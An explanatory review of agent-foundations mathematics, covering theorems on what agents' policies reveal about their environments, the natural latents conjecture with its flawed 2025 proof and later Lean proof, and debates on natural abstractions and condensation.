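Because the environment determines which policy is optimal, the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the optimal policy. The theorem shows that every policy is equally likely to be optimal, so this entropy is n log₂ m bits. The worst policy carries the same amount of information, since it is the best policy for the opposite rewards. A policy is informative here because the observer knows that it performed best or worst in this environment. Someone who saw the same table of actions without knowing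 how it had performed would learn nothing about the environment.

The exact figure also depends on the prior. It holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, but most real environments don't have that symmetry. If drivers already know that braking is usually the right response to an obstacle, they learn less from finding out that the optimal policy brakes. The paper leaves near-optimal policies, randomised policies and partial observability for future work, and real agents probably involve all three.

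### What an agent with many goals gives away

A policy for a single reward function reveals one choice per state. An agent that accepts many different goals reveals many more. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that these choices are enough to approximately reconstruct the whole table of transition probabilities.

Their agent receives goals written in a formal language, such as "reach this state, take this action, then land in that state", with alternatives joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent is deterministic, sees which state it is in, and achieves every goal of depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. If a transition has true probability p, the observer can produce an estimate p̂ with

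|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, with p = 1/2, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075.

The observer gets this estimate by making the agent bet on one of two outcomes. For example, a lever might open a door with probability 0.35. The agent can either press a red button and then aim for the door to open at most k times in 20 pulls, or press a blue button and aim for it to open more than k times. It can't switch after pressing a button. An optimal agent presses blue for k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards, and from where its choice changes, the observer can infer that the door opens about a third of the time. The observer repeats this for every state and action to fill in the table.

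Cifuentes extends the theorem in three directions, each at some cost. One extension allows the agent to randomise. The observer then looks for the value of k at which red becomes the more likely choice. Near that point the two bets are almost equally good, so an agent with some slack can mix them as it likes, which blurs the answer. For goals of depth 2n + 1 the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)c / n ) + 2c/(3n) + 1/n, where c = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

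With the same p, δ and depth as before, this is 0.12 instead of 0.075. The shortfall δ must also be less than 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose a button always does at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing about its environment.

The same bound holds under partial observability, even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive". It works because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually pull the lever 20 times, so the only decision that matters is which button to press first, and that requires knowing how often the door opens. The agent might achieve the goal without finding out that it had. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the real states, an agent to which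 everything looked the same wouldn't need to know the probabilities. So we can't learn much from the extension about how agents with poor senses cope in practice.

The remaining extension assumes a less general agent. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, and a goal about 20 pulls of the lever combines about a million possible sequences as alternatives. Cifuentes shows that a deterministic agent reveals the transition probabilities even if it can only handle goals with two alternatives. The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

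These goals, which are simpler than those in the original proof, set a run of successes against a run of failures. If the door opens a third of the time, an optimal agent would rather bet on 36 openings in a row than on 100 failures, but would switch to the failures if it needed 37 openings. The observer can work out p from the switching point. But each of these runs has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁷, so no realistic training process would ever reward an agent for choosing correctly between them, and it's hard to see how selection would produce an agent that was good at these goals. In the original proof, the better bet succeeds at least half the time.

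### A result about structure

The theorems so far do not show how a policy works internally. Winter Cross addressed this question in a talk, listed in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, that became the post *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*. Others in the winter cohort had broader subjects. Guillermo Martin discussed the reward hypothesis, Léo Cymbalista introduced computational mechanics, and Margot Stakenborg spoke about world models. Stakenborg also announced a sequence of posts comparing definitions of "world model" and drawing on physics and neuroscience.

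Cross takes up Altair's idea of ruling out look-up tables by widening the class of environments. The environment grows in stages, each adding new states and goals, and a policy's robustness is how fast its total success grows with the environment. A look-up table here has a finite number of rows and a default action for everything else. Eventually the table covers none of the new goals, and from then on it performs no better than a constant policy, which always takes the default action. So a policy that is more robust than every constant policy can't be a look-up table.

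Cross also assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. If the policy isn't a look-up table, it must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can only do that by looping through some of them, so the policy must contain at least two distinct loops.

This is a conclusion about internal structure drawn from behaviour alone, which none of the information theorems provides. It is very modest, because a machine that chooses between two actions by looking only at the last symbol of its input already has two loops, and the post acknowledges that this is "a long way" from what would make a policy an agent.

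## Natural latents: the flawed proof and the conjecture it left open

The theorems so far concern how much an agent knows about its environment, but not the concepts it uses to organize that knowledge. Two agents could make identical predictions using quite different concepts, so a question phrased in one agent's concepts might be meaningless in the other's. Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea of a natural latent partly to find out when this can't happen. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observed ones, as a doctor might use an infection to explain a fever and a cough.

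In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that agree on the probabilities of everything they can observe but use different latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's. They give conditions on the latents that guarantee this, and prove that no more general conditions would guarantee it without some further constraint.

### Two kinds of natural latent

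Let X and Y be the observed variables and Λ the latent. Λ is a stochastic natural latent, to within an error ε, if

I(X;Y|Λ), I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y) are all at most ε.

The first of these is the mediation error. When it is small, X and Y are nearly independent once we know Λ. The other two are redundancy errors. When they are small, someone who has seen X learns little more about Λ from Y, and vice versa.

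Λ is a deterministic natural latent if

I(X;Y|Λ), H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) are all at most ε.

This is stricter, because X alone must nearly settle the value of Λ, and so must Y.

With no error allowed, the difference hardly matters, because every stochastic natural latent contains a deterministic one. Suppose somebody picks either the red cards or the black cards from a pack and draws two cards from that pile, replacing the first before drawing the second. The colour is a deterministic natural latent, since either card reveals it and the cards are otherwise independent. The colour combined with an unrelated dice roll is a stochastic natural latent, because neither card gives any information about the dice roll. Dropping the dice roll leaves the colour, which is the deterministic latent.

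The problem is harder when the conditions for a natural latent hold only approximately. In an example of Harwood's, there are 32 coins, with chances of heads spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Somebody picks a coin at random and tosses it 200 times, then tosses the same coin another 200 times. X and Y are the numbers of heads in the two rounds, and Λ is the identity of the coin. X and Y are independent given Λ, but 200 tosses aren't enough to identify the coin. If it is close to fair, X leaves roughly 2 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is, and Y removes only about half a bit of that. So the redundancy error is about 0.5 bits by the stochastic definition and about 2 bits by the deterministic one.

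Harwood suggested keeping only the first bit of the coin's label, which records whether it favours heads or tails. This bit is easier to determine than the full label, and one count is usually enough. But, as a reply pointed out, the counts are no longer independent given only this bit, so it mediates less well than the full label. Getting 190 heads the first time makes 190 the second time much more likely than getting 110 would.

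Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error not much larger. They offered $500 for a proof and said that an error of 2ε or 3ε would be fine.

They wanted this because deterministic latents translate better. Suppose one agent has a deterministic natural latent Λ′ and another agent's latent Λ satisfies only the mediation condition. Given Λ, X and Y are almost independent, yet each of them almost determines Λ′. Two independent variables can't both determine something unless it is already fixed, so Λ must nearly fix Λ′:

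H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ′|X) + H(Λ′|Y)

If both agents have deterministic natural latents, this works in both directions and the two latents are nearly equivalent, a property that *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* calls uniqueness up to isomorphism. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data but give weaker guarantees. The post announcing *Natural Latents* says that an earlier paper based on stochastic latents needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. If the conjecture is true, researchers who find a stochastic latent will know that a deterministic one exists too.

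### The proof that failed

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof with a bound of 9ε in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The first step was to resample the latent, replacing Λ with a draw from its distribution given one of the observed variables, say X. The replacement depends only on X, so one redundancy error drops to zero. The latent was then improved until no error could fall without another rising. At that point, if two values of the latent were possible given the same observation, merging them would not make the latent worse. After all such mergers, the latent would be deterministic.

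All this worked only if resampling left the other errors small. Intuitively it should, since X and Y contain nearly the same information about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was supposed to prove that resampling could increase the remaining redundancy error at most ninefold.

That proof first replaced Λ with a latent that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This shrinks all the errors in proportion, so a bound that holds for tiny errors must also hold for large ones. For tiny errors, the proof approximated KL divergence using Euclidean distance. Distances obey the triangle inequality (going directly from A to C is never longer than going via B), and the bound follows quickly from that.

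Harwood and Gillen had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared just before they started, so they set out to understand it and improve the bound. They found the mistake after about 20 hours. The approximation works when the two probabilities being compared have a ratio close to 1, but the trick shrinks both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities of 1% and 2%, scaling down a thousandfold gives 0.001% and 0.002%. The difference is tiny, but the second is still twice the first. The terms dropped in the proof therefore shrink no faster than the terms kept.

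They also had a counterexample, in which the error grew more than tenfold. Gillen had at first been "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a day looking for a bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and dismissed them for the same reason. Numerical error was harder to rule out because the software Harwood and Gillen used for high-precision arithmetic did have a bug that occasionally lost precision.

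In the comments, the post's authors first suggested that the mistake might not be fatal. They then found that they could adjust the counterexample to make it worse and worse, and Gillen posted one in which the ratio of errors goes to infinity, which ruled out rescuing the step with a larger constant. The authors put the chance at over 80% that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". Harwood and Gillen were less pessimistic, because a failed step doesn't make the conclusion false, and in their searches the best deterministic latent always had less than twice the error of the best stochastic one.

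On 31 October 2025, Lorell repaired the resampling step by changing how to measure errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

It is symmetric, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so no approximation is needed. When the errors are measured this way, resampling removes one redundancy error and keeps each of the other errors to at most five times the sum of the original three.

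One reader explained that KL divergence fails here because it averages over outcomes using the first distribution's probabilities. An outcome that was rare before resampling and common afterwards therefore counts for little in the theorem's assumptions but a lot in its conclusion. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives weight to both distributions, but Lorell wasn't sure that this made it the right measure. The rest of the old proof still used KL divergence, and the original conjecture remained open.

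### Constant and copy latents

*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) describes several months of part-time work on the conjecture. It starts with latents so simple that they exist for any X and Y.

A constant latent always takes the same value. There is nothing to learn about it, so both redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is I(X;Y). A copy latent repeats one of the variables. If Λ = X, then X determines it exactly and nothing is left for Y to reveal about X, so the only error is H(Λ|Y) = H(X|Y). Copying Y instead gives an error of H(Y|X). So there is always a deterministic natural latent with an error of at most

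min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]

Copying is better than using a constant latent when the variables are strongly related, but not when they are weakly related. For example, take a pair of fair bits, X and Y, that disagree 10% of the time. Then H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits and I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits, so copying is better. If they disagree 20% of the time, H(X|Y) rises to 0.72 bits and I(X;Y) falls to 0.28 bits, so the constant latent is better.

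The worst case is at about 11% disagreement, where the two deterministic latents each have an error of 0.5 bits. The best stochastic latent that Harwood and Gillen found there takes the bits' shared value about 95% of the time when they agree, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability when they disagree. Its three errors add up to about 0.275 bits, so the deterministic error is about 1.82 times as large. Above 25% disagreement, the best stochastic latent they found is the constant one, so the ratio is 1.

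For fair bits, this is nearly proved. Harwood and Gillen found a formula for the hedging latent, with one free parameter that is a root of a degree-six polynomial. They showed that any small change to this latent makes it worse, but didn't rule out a better latent elsewhere. Making the bits unfair or giving each variable three values didn't seem to produce a worse ratio. In the three-value case, tens of hours of automated searching found ratios clustered around 1.79, though the search often got stuck on latents that weren't the best available.

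To prove the general conjecture, Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]. One of the simple latents would then always be good enough. A commenter gave a counterexample. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are identical and whose other bits are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities equal k bits. Harwood and Gillen accepted the point. The example doesn't disprove the conjecture, because the shared half is deterministic, but it shows that a proof must account for latents that copy part of a variable. The calculation for fair bits was unlikely to generalise because a single bit has no parts to copy.

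### A proof by machine

*Small Steps* mentions that an automated theorem prover might crack the problem "in the next year or two". It took about seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some deterministic function Γ of X and Y satisfies

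I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y)]

The conjecture is true, with C = 1771. Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to write the proof, and declined to write it up in prose because it is "not suitable for even impolite human company".

A computer can check that a proof is valid but not that it proves what its author intended. One reader had already written a separate formal statement of the conjecture, without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to it, which makes it unlikely that the proof is of the wrong statement.

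The proof doesn't repair the 2025 one, and it doesn't seem to use Harwood and Gillen's partial results. Lorell thanks them for finding the flaw and notes that the worst ratio they had found was roughly the same as the one from his own tests, about 1.84. Harwood and Gillen's main contribution was to reopen a question that people had thought was settled.

A constant of 1771 is too large to be very useful. For two fair bits, the constant and copy latents already guarantee an error of at most 0.5 bits, so the theorem adds something only when a stochastic latent has a total error below about 0.0003 bits. Readers working with AI models soon cut the constant to 698 and then to 96, which raises that threshold to about 0.005 bits. Another Lean proof shows that C must be at least 1.948, so some cases are worse than any Harwood and Gillen found in their searches. Lorell hopes to reduce the constant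 to between 2 and 5, with a proof that people can follow. A reader has also proved a version for any number of observed variables, with a bound that depends on that number.

The theorem limits only the sum of the errors. One reader wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy errors grow. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. It uses two fair bits, X and Y, that sometimes disagree, and a latent that copies X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates very slightly better than a constant and has tiny redundancy errors. A deterministic latent can't copy X only 1% of the time. To mediate better than a constant, it has to be a non-constant function of the bits, such as a full copy of X, and that makes the redundancy error 100 times as large. Lowering the 1% can make this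 ratio arbitrarily large.

The reader who wanted the stronger version has used a lot of computing time on the problem, but still doesn't think it "particularly important for the broader natural abstractions agenda". That agenda is about whether different minds end up with the same concepts. The theorem shows only that a deterministic natural latent exists if a stochastic one does, not that any mind will learn one. Robert Adragna, another Dovetail fellow, has taken up the question of which latents a system learns.

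### Do different minds converge on the same concepts?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same abstractions, meaning summaries that keep the information useful for prediction and drop the rest. Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when minds do converge, it is almost entirely because they are similar, not because the world comes already divided into concepts.

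Harwood's best example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels, in which a player can flip one pixel at a time. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another wants a white border around a black centre. Both see the whole grid and have to use short programs. The first will probably develop concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre". A player with unlimited memory could treat every pixel separately and use neither pair of concepts. Similarly, a system with a black-and-white camera won't develop a concept of blue. Harwood thinks that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

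The most substantial reply agreed that the systems' environments must match, but said their goals and constraints need not. The hypothesis would be falsified if capable systems with different goals didn't converge. Systems that are capable enough don't need the same senses either. People can't see radio waves, for example, but found the concept useful once their science had advanced. A system could do without natural abstractions by simulating everything in full detail, but this would take exponentially more computation or data. Weaker systems would use only some of the natural abstractions. Harwood said that this cleared up a lot.

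Another reader suggested putting both players on the same grid, so that each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. This is a good answer to the pixel game, although it works by making one player's goals part of the other's environment.

The reply about capability defends the hypothesis against Harwood's examples but makes it harder to test. Unless someone defines general capability independently, a defender can say of any system that fails to converge that it wasn't capable enough. The mathematics of natural latents doesn't settle this, because it assumes two agents that already make the same predictions about the same observations, and the systems with different cameras don't.

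### Condensation and causal variables

A natural latent may also fail to exist when a concept applies to only some of the observations. Suppose three newspapers all report an election result, and two of them also report a football score. A latent that makes all three papers independent has to include the score, but nobody can learn the score from the third paper. So no latent can both make the papers independent and be learned from each one.

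Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for this by giving each group of observations its own latent. The election result would belong to all three papers, the score to two of them, and each paper's remaining content to that paper alone. To evaluate such a model on a set of papers, one adds up the information in every latent that contributes to any of them and compares the total with the entropy of the set. In a good model, the total is only slightly larger than the entropy for every set. A single latent containing everything would be fine for describing all three papers together but wasteful for describing the third alone. Abram Demski's *Condensation* contrasts this approach with Shannon's information theory, which is about encoding everything at once.

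If two models both have perfect scores, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the more widely shared latents above it. Daniel C and Gillen showed in 2026 that the agreement result for exact natural latents is a special case of this. They also showed that any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation with at most double the error. Conversely, a condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent, which one can recover from all but one of the observations. In the newspaper example, this latent is the election result and the score together, which a reader can learn from any two papers.

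Eisenstat's paper has a reputation for being difficult. *Condensation* (Harwood, 22 November 2026) goes through the paper's definitions and scoring functions slowly, with examples, and leaves the main theorems to a sequel.

In all of these theories, a concept's quality depends on how well it organises information. Dovetail also lists an explainer of a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, in which the criterion is causal. A high-level variable is good if changing it has the same effect however the change is made. The number of pills a patient takes fails this test, because the effect of one more pill depends on which pill it is.
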